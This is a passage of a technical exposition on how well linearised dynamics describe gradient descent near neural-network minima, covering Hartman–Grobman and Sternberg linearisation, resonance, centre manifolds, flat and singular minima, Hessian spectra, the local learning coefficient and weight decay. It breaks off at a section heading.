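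The method is inconclusive when some eigenvalue has real part zero and none is positive, because stability then depends on the remainder. *Inertial Newton Algorithms Avoiding Strict Saddle Points* (Castera, 2021) compares the functions ½a² + ½b² + ab and a³ + b². At the origin, both have Hessian eigenvalues 0 and 2, the same as the two-weight network at (1, 1). The origin is a minimum of the first function but not of the second, on which gradient flow diverges from any start with negative a.

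### The Hartman–Grobman theorem

Philip Hartman and David Grobman independently proved a theorem that concerns every trajectory near the equilibrium. Suppose the right-hand side of a differential equation has continuous first derivatives and no eigenvalue of A has real part zero, so that the equilibrium is hyperbolic. Then on some neighbourhood of the equilibrium there is a continuous, invertible change of coordinates h, with a continuous inverse, such that

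h(δ(t)) = exp(At) h(δ(0))

for as long as the trajectory stays in that neighbourhood. In the new coordinates the nonlinear system is exactly linear. Such an h is a topological conjugacy.

The Hartman-Grobman theorem for maps covers gradient descent. The lecture notes *Hartman-Grobman Theorem* state it for a continuously differentiable map F whose derivative A at a fixed point has no eigenvalues that are 0 or have absolute value 1. Near the fixed point, there is then a topological conjugacy h satisfying h(F(δ)) = A h(δ).

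The proof looks for h in the form δ + v(δ), with v bounded. Along the contracting directions, the conjugacy equation becomes

v(δ) = A v(F⁻¹(δ)) − R(F⁻¹(δ))

Repeated substitution starting from v = 0 converges because each round multiplies the remaining error by at most a fixed factor below 1. The equation contains F⁻¹, so no eigenvalue may be 0. A similar equation, with F in place of F⁻¹, handles the expanding directions. If an eigenvalue has absolute value 1, the factor reaches 1 and this argument no longer shows convergence.

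For gradient descent the eigenvalues are 1 − ηλ, so the theorem excludes three values of ηλ.

At ηλ = 0 the multiplier is 1 and the direction is flat. For example, gradient descent on one weight with loss ¼δ⁴ follows the rule δ → δ − ηδ³, which moves every point except 0. The linear system leaves every point where it is, so no change of coordinates can match the two, because it would have to turn moving points into fixed ones.

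At ηλ = 2 the multiplier is −1, and the linear system alternates between δ and −δ. For the loss ½λδ² + ¼cδ⁴, the exact update is δ → −δ(1 + ηcδ²). The oscillation grows if c is positive and dies out if c is negative, so the linear system doesn't determine stability here.

At ηλ = 1 (η = 0.1 in the example), the multiplier is 0. The linear system then sends y to 0 in one step, flattening the plane onto the x-axis. The true rule sends y to 0.1x² and keeps starting points with x ≠ 0 distinct, so no invertible change of coordinates can turn one system into the other. Excluding this case does not affect convergence, because Lyapunov's method still applies.

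For a given minimum, ηλ is exactly 1 or 2 only by coincidence. But ηλ = 0 is normal in networks with more weights than training examples. Of the two-weight network's equilibria, only the saddle meets the hypotheses. Its multipliers are 1 + η and 1 − η, so it meets them unless η is 1 or 2.

### What a topological conjugacy preserves at a minimum

The lecture notes *MATH 552 (2023W1) Lecture 8* (2023) state that two hyperbolic equilibria of flows are topologically equivalent exactly when they have the same numbers of contracting and expanding directions. At the saddle of the two-weight network, these numbers imply that almost every nearby trajectory leaves. But at a strict minimum every direction contracts, so under gradient flow all strict minima with the same number of weights are equivalent.

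The equations dδ/dt = −δ and dδ/dt = −100δ are therefore equivalent too, although the second decays a hundred times faster. Jongeneel (2025), in *A generalized global Hartman-Grobman theorem for asymptotically stable semiflows*, gives an explicit conjugacy, which for these rates is

h(δ) = sgn(δ)|δ|¹⁰⁰

Multiplying δ by exp(−t) multiplies h(δ) by exp(−100t), as required. The change of coordinates h maps 0.9 to about 0.00003 and 0.5 to about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so it preserves neither distances nor rates. Jongeneel also shows that a linear change of coordinates cannot turn one rate into a different one.

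For gradient descent, the product of all the contracting multipliers must also have the same sign in both systems, and so must the product of the expanding ones. With a single weight, this condition distinguishes a smooth approach to the minimum from overshooting at every step. With two weights, if both directions overshoot, the two negative multipliers have a positive product, so the system is equivalent to one in which neither overshoots.

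Kvalheim and Sontag (2025), in *Global linearization without hyperbolicity*, prove that any asymptotically stable equilibrium, hyperbolic or not, is topologically conjugate to dδ/dt = −δ in the same number of dimensions. Their construction uses a quantity that decreases along every trajectory, such as the loss for gradient flow near a strict minimum. Each trajectory crosses a small closed surface of constant loss exactly once. The new coordinates place a point in the direction set by where its trajectory crosses that surface, at distance exp(−s) from the origin, where s is the time since the crossing. In these coordinates every trajectory decays at rate 1, regardless of the curvatures.

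The construction even covers a minimum with no curvature. Gradient flow on ¼δ⁴ follows dδ/dt = −δ³, so δ decays like 1/√(2t), more slowly than any exponential. But the new coordinate sgn(δ)exp(−1/(2δ²)) decays in exact proportion to exp(−t).

At a minimum of the loss, the Hartman–Grobman theorem adds almost nothing to Lyapunov's conclusion that nearby trajectories converge. It gives no basis for predicting training speed. It also doesn't support the argument that deep networks inherit the smallest-norm solutions of linear models, because its conjugacy can distort distances and so change which end point has the smallest norm.

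### Hartman's theorem on differentiable linearisation

These distortions are impossible if h and its inverse are differentiable. Let B be the matrix of the nonlinear system's linear part. Differentiating the conjugacy equation at the equilibrium gives

Dh(0) exp(Bt) = exp(At) Dh(0)

where Dh(0) is the matrix of first derivatives of h. The matrices A and B then have the same eigenvalues, so the rates 1 and 100 are no longer interchangeable. The same holds for rotation. Castera bases an analysis of when one optimiser's trajectories spiral into a minimum on the Hartman–Grobman theorem. A topological conjugacy can unwind a spiral, since the count of contracting directions ignores rotation, so the conclusion needs a differentiable one.

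Hartman proved in 1960 that such a conjugacy exists for contractions, maps whose multipliers all have absolute value below 1. *On a differentiable linearization theorem of Philip Hartman* (Newhouse, 2015) states the theorem precisely. If the map is invertible near the fixed point and its derivative changes by at most a constant times the distance moved, then the conjugacy has a continuous derivative that changes by at most a constant times the distance raised to some power β > 0. Gradient descent meets these conditions if the loss has continuous third derivatives, 0 < ηλ < 2 for every curvature λ, and no ηλ equals 1. *Global linearization and fiber bundle structure of invariant manifolds* (2017) notes the corresponding result for flows near an exponentially stable equilibrium.

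This result does bound the error of the linear system. One can choose h so that it differs from the identity by at most a constant times ‖δ‖^(1+β). Following a trajectory into the new coordinates, along the linear system and back again gives, for gradient flow,

‖δ(t) − exp(−Ht)δ₀‖ ≤ C‖δ₀‖^(1+β) exp(−λ_min t)

with some constant C. Compared with the starting displacement, the error is smaller by a factor of order ‖δ₀‖^β, and it decays at least as fast as the slowest direction.

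Continuous second derivatives of the loss are not enough. Newhouse reproduces an example by Shlomo Sternberg, the map

δ → aδ(1 − 1/log|δ|)

with a between 0 and 1. Its multiplier tends to a, but so slowly that the ratio of the true displacement to the linear prediction aⁿδ₀ grows without limit, roughly as a power of n. No differentiable conjugacy exists. The smoothness required between these extremes depends on the spread of the curvatures. For two weights, *Sharp regularity of linearization for $C^{1,1}$ hyperbolic diffeomorphisms* (2013) reports a condition that, for gradient flow, lets the Hessian change like distance to a power α above 1 − λ_min/λ_max, where λ_max is the sharpness. With curvatures 1 and 10, α has to exceed 0.9.

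The theorem's restriction to contractions also matters, because Hartman found a quadratic map in three dimensions, with a saddle at the origin, that has no differentiable linearisation. Newhouse also cites contractions in infinitely many dimensions that have none. The theorem covers large networks because they have finitely many weights, but the infinite-dimensional counterexamples suggest that the constants may get worse and the neighbourhood may shrink as the number of weights grows.

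### How a slow direction drives a fast one

Start the example at (0.1, 0.1). The linear system predicts x = 0.1exp(−t) and y = 0.1exp(−10t). In the true flow, the term x² keeps pushing y upwards while x decays. Substituting x ≈ x₀exp(−t), where x₀ and y₀ are the starting values, into the equation for y and solving it gives, to leading order,

y(t) = (y₀ − x₀²/8) exp(−10t) + (x₀²/8) exp(−2t)

The second term has a coefficient of only 0.00125, but it decays at rate 2 instead of 10, and it becomes the larger of the two at about t = 0.55. At t = 1 the formula gives 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, against 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ for the linear system. The full flow gives a slightly larger value, because x is also about 2 percent above its linear prediction:

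| Time | x, linear system | x, gradient flow | y, linear system | y, gradient flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0607 | 0.0619 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |
| 1 | 0.0368 | 0.0376 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 0.0135 | 0.0138 | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

At t = 1 the true y, the coordinate along the fast direction, is about 40 times the linear prediction, and at t = 2 it is more than 100,000 times the prediction. This does not contradict Hartman's theorem, which bounds the size of the whole error vector but not the relative error along y. At t = 1 the error vector is about 0.0008 long, or 2 percent of the displacement, and most of it lies along x. The linear system predicts the loss at t = 1 to within about 4 percent.

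The difference can mislead anyone who estimates curvature by observing training along a single sharp eigenvector. Fitting an exponential to the late decay of y would give a curvature of 2 instead of the true value of 10, because the trajectory has by then settled onto the curve y ≈ x²/8, where y falls only because x does.

Two directions with curvatures λⱼ and λₖ can drive a third one at rate λⱼ + λₖ. The slowest such rate is 2λ_min, so a direction is safe from this effect if its curvature is below 2λ_min. Newhouse's proof uses a related condition. For gradient flow it reads

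λ_max < (1 + α)λ_min

for some α below 1. When it holds and the Hessian changes at most like distance to the power α, the conjugacy is as smooth as the map, and the linear system is accurate in relative terms along every direction that the start excites appreciably. Deep networks, whose curvatures span many orders of magnitude, are nowhere near this condition.

### Resonance and Sternberg's theorem

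A change of coordinates removes the leading part of this effect. With u = y − x²/8, the equation for y becomes

du/dt = −10u − ½x²y

The quadratic term has gone and only a cubic one remains. The 8 is the difference between the fast curvature, 10, and the rate 2 at which x² decays. One can remove the remaining terms order by order in the same way. Each time, a term containing x₁^n₁ x₂^n₂ … in the equation for direction k requires division by

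λₖ − (n₁λ₁ + n₂λ₂ + …)

where the whole numbers nⱼ add up to at least 2. If this difference is zero, the division is impossible, and the curvatures are resonant.

Sternberg's theorem, from the 1950s, guarantees a linearisation with several continuous derivatives if the system is smooth enough and its eigenvalues have no resonances. *Smooth Linearization of Nonautonomous Differential Equations with a Nonuniform Dichotomy* (2019) states that the number of derivatives depends on the smoothness of the original system and on the non-resonance condition. One-dimensional systems need no non-resonance condition, because a nonzero λ cannot equal nλ for n ≥ 2. Newhouse credits Sternberg's 1957 paper with this case, in which a conjugacy with k − 1 continuous derivatives linearises a contraction with k ≥ 2.

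Hartman's theorem needs no condition on resonances, but it guarantees little more than one derivative of the change of coordinates. Sternberg's theorem guarantees higher derivatives too, so one can compute corrections to the linear solution to a chosen order, such as the x₀²/8 above.

To see a resonance, replace 5y² by y² in the loss. The curvatures are then 1 and 2, and the difference 2 − (1 + 1) is zero. Kogelbauer and de la Llave (2026), in *Existence and Regularity of Stable Resonant Spectral Submanifolds and Linearization Maps*, solve the system dx/dt = −x, dy/dt = −2y + x², which is the gradient flow without the term 2xy. The solution is

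y(t) = (y₀ + x₀²t) exp(−2t)

The forcing term x² decays at exactly the natural rate of y, like pushing a swing in time with its motion, and this produces the extra factor t. Eliminating t gives trajectories of the form

y = Cx² − x² log|x|

for x ≠ 0. Their second derivative at the minimum is infinite, whereas the linear system's trajectories y = Cx² are perfectly smooth. No conjugacy with two continuous derivatives can turn one family into the other. A conjugacy with one continuous derivative exists, as Hartman's theorem requires. The new coordinate y + x² log|x| satisfies the linear equation exactly.

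Kogelbauer and de la Llave calculate how smooth the conjugacy can be at a resonant stable equilibrium when the system is analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series. Resonances of higher order reduce the smoothness less. The curvatures 1 and 10 of the original example are also resonant, because ten times 1 is 10, but the formula still gives a conjugacy with nine continuous derivatives. A strict minimum has only finitely many resonances, since for gradient flow the numbers nⱼ cannot add up to more than λ_max/λ_min. But when that ratio is a million, there can be an enormous number of resonances and near-resonances, and near-resonances produce large corrections because they involve dividing by a tiny difference.

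In gradient descent, resonance occurs when a product of multipliers equals another multiplier, so it depends on the step size. With η = 0.1, curvatures 1 and 1.9 are exactly resonant, because their multipliers are 0.9 and 0.81, and 0.9² = 0.81. Curvatures 1 and 2 have multipliers 0.9 and 0.8, so they are nearly resonant. With these curvatures, starting from (0.1, 0.1) and again ignoring the term 2xy, y is multiplied by 0.81 at each step, compared with 0.8 in the linear system. After 20 steps (t = 2), y is 28 percent larger than in the linear system.

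Under gradient flow from the same start, y is 20 percent larger than the linear prediction at t = 2. With curvatures 1 and 10, y is more than 100,000 times larger than predicted at that time, even though the conjugacy is much smoother. The large relative errors come from the gap between the curvatures. A smoother change of coordinates does not remove them, because the weights still follow the curved path.

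## Flat directions and surfaces of minima

The linearisation theorems do not cover minima with flat directions. The linear system may still be accurate there, depending on how the minima near w* are arranged. If they form a smooth surface and the loss curves upward in every direction away from it, the linear system describes the approach to the surface well and predicts the end point almost correctly. Where two such surfaces cross, it can predict that the weights do not move when the loss is in fact falling.

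### Counting the zero eigenvalues

At an interpolating minimum, the rank of the Hessian (its number of nonzero eigenvalues) cannot exceed the number of rows of J, which is qN for a network with q outputs and N training examples. So if the network has M weights, at least M − qN eigenvalues are exactly zero. One of the image classifiers in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* has 28 million weights and was trained on 50,000 images. With ten outputs per image, J has 500,000 rows, so at an interpolating minimum at least 27.5 million eigenvalues (98 percent) would be zero.

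Counting the Jacobian's rows gives no useful bound on its rank when the rows outnumber the weights. Meterez and colleagues trained a language model with 168 million weights, including its embedding layers, on 3 billion tokens (fragments of words). The model scores each of 8,192 possible next tokens, so its Jacobian has about 25 trillion rows, far more than the number of weights.

Symmetries can produce flat directions regardless of the amount of data. In a network with two linear layers, replacing W₁ by AW₁ and W₂ by W₂A⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible matrix A. Mehta, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *The loss surface of deep linear networks*, conclude that if such a network has an equilibrium with some nonzero weights, it has a continuous family of equilibria. They also point out that the Hessian can have a zero eigenvalue at an isolated equilibrium. For example, the loss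 ¼δ⁴ has one at its only minimum. So the number of zero eigenvalues does not determine whether neighbouring points are also minima.

### What measured spectra look like

*Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016) compared the eigenvalues before and after training. Most lay in a bulk around zero, with a few large ones outside it. The bulk depended on the architecture, and the large eigenvalues depended on the data. Enlarging the network left the large eigenvalues unchanged and concentrated the bulk more sharply around zero. *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* found the same pattern in full-size image classifiers, with about as many large eigenvalues as classes. According to Meterez and colleagues, *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* also found this split.

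Measurements on very large language models are much coarser. *HessFormer* (2025) estimated the Hessian spectrum of a DeepSeek model with 70 billion weights, and Granziol and Juarev estimated that of an OpenAI model with 120 billion. Both used about ten Lanczos steps, which resolve eigenvalues only down to about a hundredth of the largest. This is too coarse to identify flat directions. Granziol and Juarev found very large negative eigenvalues, so the OpenAI model was not at a minimum of the loss they measured. They call the plot "only indicative" because they do not know what data the model was trained on.

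The measured spectrum also depends on the numerical settings. On a model with 160 million weights, Granziol and Juarev saw separate large eigenvalues when the ε in their difference formula was between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, but at 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix.

Meterez and colleagues measured furthest into the small eigenvalues. At small and medium batch sizes, the largest eigenvalues formed a group with about as many members as the model's vocabulary has tokens. The eigenvalues below this group followed a power law, with the i-th largest proportional to about i^(−0.96) for the Gauss–Newton matrix and i^(−0.65) for the Hessian. This tail was the same at every batch size apart from a constant factor, and the spectrum changed little over the second half of training.

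A power-law spectrum has no gap between curved and flat directions. If the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/i, the number of directions with curvature above some level is inversely proportional to that level. In the linear system, training for ten times as many steps then lets about ten times as many directions settle, so whether a direction counts as flat depends on the length of training.

Small measured curvatures may also be positive for a structural reason. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026), which shares its main title with the early study, averages the Hessian over random initial weights. The symmetry of this average makes one small positive eigenvalue repeat a number of times proportional to the square of the network's width. For a single random draw of the weights, almost all the eigenvalues are then near zero if the network is wide.

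### The centre manifold

Near an equilibrium with zero eigenvalues, split the displacement into a part x along the flat directions and a part y along the curved ones. Gradient flow then has the form

dx/dt = g(x, y)
dy/dt = −Λy + h(x, y)

where Λ is the diagonal matrix of the nonzero curvatures, and g and h contain only terms of second and higher order. The linear system drops g and h, so in it x never changes.

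The centre manifold theorem describes what the full system does. *Theory of Deep Learning III* uses it in this form: through the equilibrium runs a smooth surface y = c(x), the centre manifold, which touches the flat directions there, and nearby trajectories approach some trajectory inside it exponentially fast. Within the surface the motion follows

dx/dt = g(x, c(x))

Everything on the right-hand side comes from the terms the linear system dropped. The Hessian therefore cannot determine whether the weights stay where they are, return to the equilibrium or move away. *Theory of Deep Learning III* assumes they do not move away, based on experience with training networks.

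To see the three outcomes, take the loss

L(x,y) = ½y² − x²y + kx⁴

For every value of k, the Hessian at the origin has curvature 0 along x and 1 along y. Gradient flow is

dx/dt = 2xy − 4kx³
dy/dt = −y + x²

The fast coordinate y settles to about x², and putting this into the equation for x gives

dx/dt ≈ (2 − 4k)x³

With k = 1, x returns to zero, but only as 1/(2√t). With k = ¼, x grows, so the weights leave the origin. With k = ½, the loss equals ½(y − x²)², so every point on the parabola y = x² is a minimum, and x stops moving once y has settled.

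Ignoring the bend of the centre manifold by setting y = 0 instead of y = x² would give dx/dt = −4kx³ and lead to the false conclusion that x returns to the origin at k = ¼.

### Clean surfaces of minima

When k = ½, the manifold of minima is clean, meaning that the flat directions at each of its points are exactly the directions tangent to it. Geometers call a loss with this property Morse–Bott. In dynamical systems, the manifold is called normally hyperbolic, because trajectories contract towards it faster than anything moves along it. The manifold is then itself the centre manifold, and since each of its points is an equilibrium, the reduced equation is dx/dt = 0, as the linear system predicts.

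Every gradient-flow trajectory that starts close enough to a clean surface converges to a point on it. Write π(w₀) for the end point reached from the start w₀. A start on the surface does not move. A small displacement along a curved eigenvector decays straight back, apart from second-order terms. The first derivative of π at w* is therefore P, the projection onto the flat directions, and

π(w₀) = w* + P(w₀ − w*) + terms of second order in w₀ − w*

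The first two terms on the right are the end point of the linear system, which is why halving the displacement in the worked example cut the error to a quarter.

All starting points that share an end point form a sheet that crosses the surface of minima at a right angle. In the two-weight network, these sheets are the curves on which a² − b² is constant, and in the linear system they become parallel straight lines. The dynamics near a clean surface are also topologically conjugate to the linear system, although the Hartman–Grobman theorem does not apply. To construct the conjugacy, one can use the end point as the flat coordinates, which never change, and the position within the sheet as the remaining coordinates, which shrink to zero.

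Stability needs a new definition, because gradient descent has no chance of converging to one chosen point among infinitely many minima. Chemnitz and colleagues call a minimum stable if, for every neighbourhood of it on the surface, however small, gradient descent converges into that neighbourhood from a set of starting points with positive volume. The condition 0 < ηλ < 2 then has to hold only for the nonzero curvatures λ, and the minimum is unstable if any ηλ exceeds 2.

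Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar (2024), in *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates*, apply this test to the two-weight network, where it gives a² + b² ≤ 2/η. With η = 0.4, the minima on the positive branch that pass lie between (2.19, 0.46) and (0.46, 2.19). With η above 1, no minimum passes. MacDonald and Vidal show that gradient descent at step sizes close to the threshold also drifts along the surface, by a second-order amount at each step.

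### When the minima form a clean surface

MacDonald and Vidal show that the interpolating minima form a clean surface if the vector y of correct answers is a regular value of the network f. This means that some weights fit y exactly and J has full rank qN at all such weights. By the regular value theorem, the minima then form a smooth surface of dimension M − qN. The surface is clean because its tangent directions are exactly the flat directions, those with Jv = 0. In the two-weight network, J = (b, a) is nonzero wherever ab = 1, so the condition holds.

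Sard's theorem, a result about smooth maps, states that the values that fail this condition have zero volume. Chemnitz and colleagues deduce that for almost every training set, the interpolating minima of an overparametrised network, if any exist, form a smooth surface of dimension M − qN.

Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar prove that the minima of linear networks with squared error form a smooth surface. They also report a theorem by Cooper that establishes such a surface for wide networks with a smooth version of ReLU. MacDonald and Vidal show that their own condition holds for products of several weight matrices, provided that no layer is narrower than the output and the target matrix has full rank and a single largest singular value.

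"Almost every" is weaker than it sounds, because real targets are not random. If the two-weight network's target is 0 instead of 1, its minima are the points with ab = 0, and J vanishes at one of them, the origin. This happens only for target 0, but targets close to 0 also limit where the linear approximation holds. For a small positive target ε, the curvature at the balanced minimum a = b = √ε is only 2ε, and the linear system there is accurate only at distances well below √ε.

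The same problem occurs in larger networks when the target is simpler than the network. For example, a network might have two linear layers with 2 × 2 weight matrices, uncorrelated inputs, and a target matrix with 1 and 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. J has full rank 4 at the solution where W₁ is the identity and W₂ equals the target, but rank 3 at the solution where both equal the target. Replacing the diagonal 0 in this second solution by a in W₁ and b in W₂ leaves an error of ab in the lower-right corner and no error elsewhere, so the loss is ½(ab)². The target needs only one hidden unit, and the second unit's weights are at a singular minimum when a = b = 0.

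### A singular minimum

For L(a,b) = ½(ab)², gradient flow is

da/dt = −ab²
db/dt = −a²b

The minima fill both axes. At the origin, all second derivatives vanish, so H = 0 and the linear system predicts no motion. The centre manifold there is the whole plane, so the centre manifold theorem does not simplify the dynamics.

Start at a = b = s₀. The two weights stay equal, and their common value s follows ds/dt = −s³, which has the solution

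s² = 1/(2t + 1/s₀²)

The loss is ½s⁴, which approaches 1/(8t²) for large t. Starting from a = b = 1, the true loss is 0.0011 at time 10, whereas the linear system gives a constant loss of 0.5.

The flow conserves a² − b², so training reaches the origin only if it starts with a = b or a = −b. If a² − b² is some c > 0, training ends on the a-axis at distance √c from the origin, where the minima form a smooth surface and the curvature is c. The loss eventually decays as exp(−2ct), but it follows the power law until t is about 1/c. From (1, 0.99), c is about 0.02 and the power law lasts until roughly t = 50, by which time the loss has fallen from 0.49 to 0.00004. The linear system at the end point describes only the decay of this remaining loss, even though the end point is not singular.

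One can read the rate of decay from the length of the gradient. Under gradient flow the loss obeys

dL/dt = −‖∇L‖²

Near a clean surface of minima, the loss L at distance d along a direction of curvature λ is ½λd², and the gradient has length λd, which is proportional to L^½. Under gradient flow, L decreases at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, so it decays exponentially. If the gradient's length is instead proportional to L^θ with θ > ½, the loss decays more slowly, in proportion to t^(−1/(2θ−1)), where t is training time. For example, when L = ½(ab)² and a = b = s, the loss is proportional to s⁴ and the gradient's length is proportional to s³, so θ = ¾ and the loss falls as t⁻².

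### One surplus neuron

A power law of this kind occurs in a standard model of learning, in which a "student" network is trained to imitate a "teacher". *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron* (Xu and Du, 2023) studies the case where the teacher is one ReLU neuron, with output max(0, v·x) for input x and a fixed vector v. The student's output is the sum of n such neurons with weight vectors w₁, …, wₙ. The inputs are Gaussian, the loss is the squared error averaged over the input distribution, and the student's weights start small and random.

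The loss converges exponentially when n = 1, as earlier work had proved, but falls as t⁻³ for any n ≥ 2. Xu and Du prove an upper bound of this order for gradient descent with a small step size, and a matching lower bound for gradient flow. In their simulations, the slowdown appeared for every n ≥ 2 they tried.

Training goes through three phases. The student neurons first turn towards v while they are still short. They then grow until their sum nearly matches v, and the gap between the sum and v shrinks exponentially. In the last phase, the small remaining differences in direction between the student neurons decay only as 1/t, and the loss is proportional to the cube of these differences.

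The cube comes from the kink in the ReLU function. If the directions of two neurons differ by a small angle φ, only inputs in a wedge of width φ activate one neuron but not the other. Within that wedge the error is of order φ, so its average square over all inputs is of order φ² · φ = φ³. A cubic loss has zero curvature at its minimum, so the Hessian does not determine the convergence rate in this last phase. The gradient of a cubic loss is proportional to L^⅔, which matches the lower bound that Xu and Du prove near the minimum.

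| Type of minimum | Gradient length | Loss at late times |
|---|---|---|
| Clean surface | proportional to L^½ | decays exponentially |
| Surplus ReLU neurons (Xu and Du) | proportional to L^⅔ | proportional to t⁻³ |
| ½(ab)², started at a = b | proportional to L^¾ | proportional to t⁻² |

Smooth activations have no such wedge. Xu and Du mention simulations by Richert and colleagues with a smooth activation, the error function, in which the loss fell as t⁻², as it does for the example ½(ab)².

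The theorem concerns an average over infinitely many inputs. With a finite training set, the wedges would eventually become too thin to contain any example. The student neurons would then switch on for the same examples as the teacher, the training loss would depend only on the sum of the student neurons, and convergence would be exponential again. The slow phase could still last for an entire realistic training run.

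### The local learning coefficient

The rank of the Hessian is a natural measure of how many directions affect the loss near a minimum, and *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) uses it as an effective dimension for this reason. But the rank doesn't count directions along which the loss rises more slowly than quadratically.

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, propose a measure that includes them. Take a small ball around a minimum w* and let V(ε) be the volume of the weights in it whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) behaves like

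ε^κ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

times a constant, where m is a positive whole number. The exponent κ is the local learning coefficient. A small κ means that much of the neighbourhood has low loss.

Each direction with positive curvature restricts the weights to a width proportional to √ε, which adds ½ to κ. At a strict minimum, κ is half the number of weights. On a clean surface, it is half the rank of the Hessian, because the tangent directions contribute nothing. At a singular minimum, κ can exceed half the rank. For the loss ¼δ⁴, the rank is zero, but the low-loss region has width proportional to ε^¼, so κ = ¼. For ½(ab)² at the origin, the rank is also zero, but κ = ½ and m = 2.

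*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) checks this counting in a small model that compresses six features into two dimensions. The coefficient is 8.5 at the equilibrium where the six features form a hexagon and 7 at the one where five of them form a pentagon. The hexagon fixes three more weights than the pentagon, two in the weight matrix and one in the bias, and at 1/2 per weight these account for the whole difference of 3/2. The hexagon has the lower loss, 0.048 against 0.069.

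A trained network is too large for computing V(ε) directly, so Lau and colleagues estimate κ by sampling. They run a noisy version of gradient descent that visits weights w with probability proportional to

exp(−(N/log N) L(w) − ½τ‖w − w*‖²)

where the term with τ keeps the samples near w*. The estimate is N/log N times the average rise in loss above its value at w*.

For a ResNet18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, the estimate was lower after training with larger learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum. These changes also raised accuracy on new images. The training loss could not have distinguished most of these runs, because it went to zero in them.

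A low estimate does not prove that a minimum is singular. If the loss were exactly quadratic, the sampling formula would give

½ Σᵢ λᵢ / (λᵢ + τ log N / N)

This is half the rank with a soft cutoff, so curvatures well above τ log N/N count fully and those well below it hardly count. With 50,000 examples, the cutoff is about 0.0002τ. A quadratic loss with a power-law spectrum would therefore also give an estimate far below half the number of weights.

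To test for singular geometry, the sampled estimate can be compared with this sum, computed from the measured Hessian at the same weights. An estimate clearly above the sum would mean that the loss rises along directions where the Hessian has almost no curvature, as it does near a singular minimum. The drop in the ResNet18 estimates shows that the low-loss region changes shape with the training settings, but not whether the cause is smaller curvatures or singular geometry.

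### What weight decay changes

Weight decay adds a penalty (γ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, with a small constant γ. In the two-weight network the loss becomes

L(a,b) = ½(ab − 1)² + (γ/2)(a² + b²)

For γ between 0 and 1, two isolated minima at a = b = ±√(1 − γ) replace the two-branched curve of minima. At each, the Hessian has 1 on the diagonal and 1 − 2γ off it, so its eigenvalues are 2 − 2γ across the valley and 2γ along it. Both eigenvalues are positive, so each minimum is a hyperbolic equilibrium and the theorems of the last section apply.

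But convergence along the valley is very slow. With γ = 10⁻⁴ and η = 0.1, a displacement across the valley shrinks by a factor of e in about 5 steps, while a displacement along it takes about 50,000. Lyapunov's argument guarantees convergence only within a distance of the minimum proportional to the smallest curvature, which is 0.0002 here.

The true flow does better than that guarantee suggests. Weight decay changes the conserved quantity a² − b² into one that decays according to

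d(a² − b²)/dt = −2γ(a² − b²)

at every point of the plane. The linear system thus has the right rate for this quantity however far away training starts. It does not have the right rate for the weights themselves. Far along the valley b is tiny and a is close to the square root of a² − b², so a decays at rate γ, half the linear prediction.

Weight decay also limits how long power-law decay lasts at a singular minimum. For ½(ab)² with the same penalty, the Hessian at the origin is γ times the identity. Starting from a = b, the loss follows the power law until a² falls to about γ, then decays exponentially. The change happens at roughly t = 1/(2γ), which is 5,000 for γ = 10⁻⁴.

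The penalty does not remove every flat direction. It adds γ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian, but it also stops the network from fitting the data exactly, so the residual term Σₖ rₖ∇²fₖ no longer vanishes. Along a direction v with Jv = 0, the curvature is γ plus the contribution of the residual term, which is also of order γ and can have either sign. In the two-weight network, the residual is −γ and its term contributes +γ along the valley, so the curvature is 2γ. In a wider linear network, the term can contribute −γ, which makes the curvature zero.

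The smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden units and one output, a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, trained towards a target of 1 with weight decay γ. Rotating (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂) by the same angle changes neither the output nor the sum of the squared weights. The minima therefore form a circle, which includes the point a₁ = b₁ = √(1 − γ), a₂ = b₂ = 0. At that point, the Hessian block for a₂ and b₂ has γ on the diagonal and −γ off it, so its eigenvalues are 2γ and 0.

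The same holds for rotations between any two neighbouring layers of a deep linear network. If a hidden layer has a single unit, the only possible rotation is a change of sign, which is why the two-weight network kept only two separate minima. Mehta and colleagues construct a linear network with two hidden units that has a continuous family of minima for every penalty strength from 0 up to about 9.9.

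An activation function that acts on each hidden unit separately generally breaks the rotation symmetry. Mehta and colleagues describe numerical work on a network with one hidden layer of tanh units, where any nonzero penalty removed the constant zero eigenvalues. They caution that this may not hold in general, because a network's symmetries depend on its architecture, activation and data.

To remove flat directions in deep linear networks, Mehta and colleagues give every weight its own penalty coefficient. They prove that for almost all choices of positive coefficients, every equilibrium without zero weights is isolated and has an invertible Hessian. The proof again uses Sard's theorem. Changing one weight's coefficient changes the corresponding entry of the gradient in proportion to that weight, so if no weight is zero, the coefficients can shift the gradient in any direction. A second theorem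 covers equilibria with a given pattern of zero weights, but only for the curvatures along the nonzero weights. They also find that penalised deep linear networks can have local minima that are not global, whereas every local minimum is global without a penalty.

The curvature gained in this way is small. In the example with two hidden units, suppose the coefficient is γ₁ for the first unit's weights and γ₂ for the second's, with γ₁ < γ₂. The circle of minima shrinks to two points at which only the first unit contributes to the output, and the curvature along the old circle becomes γ₂ − γ₁. If γ₁ = 10⁻⁴ and γ₂ is ten percent larger, this curvature is 10⁻⁵. At η = 0.1, a displacement along the circle then takes about a million steps to shrink by a factor of e.

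## The argument that deep networks inherit the behaviour of linear ones

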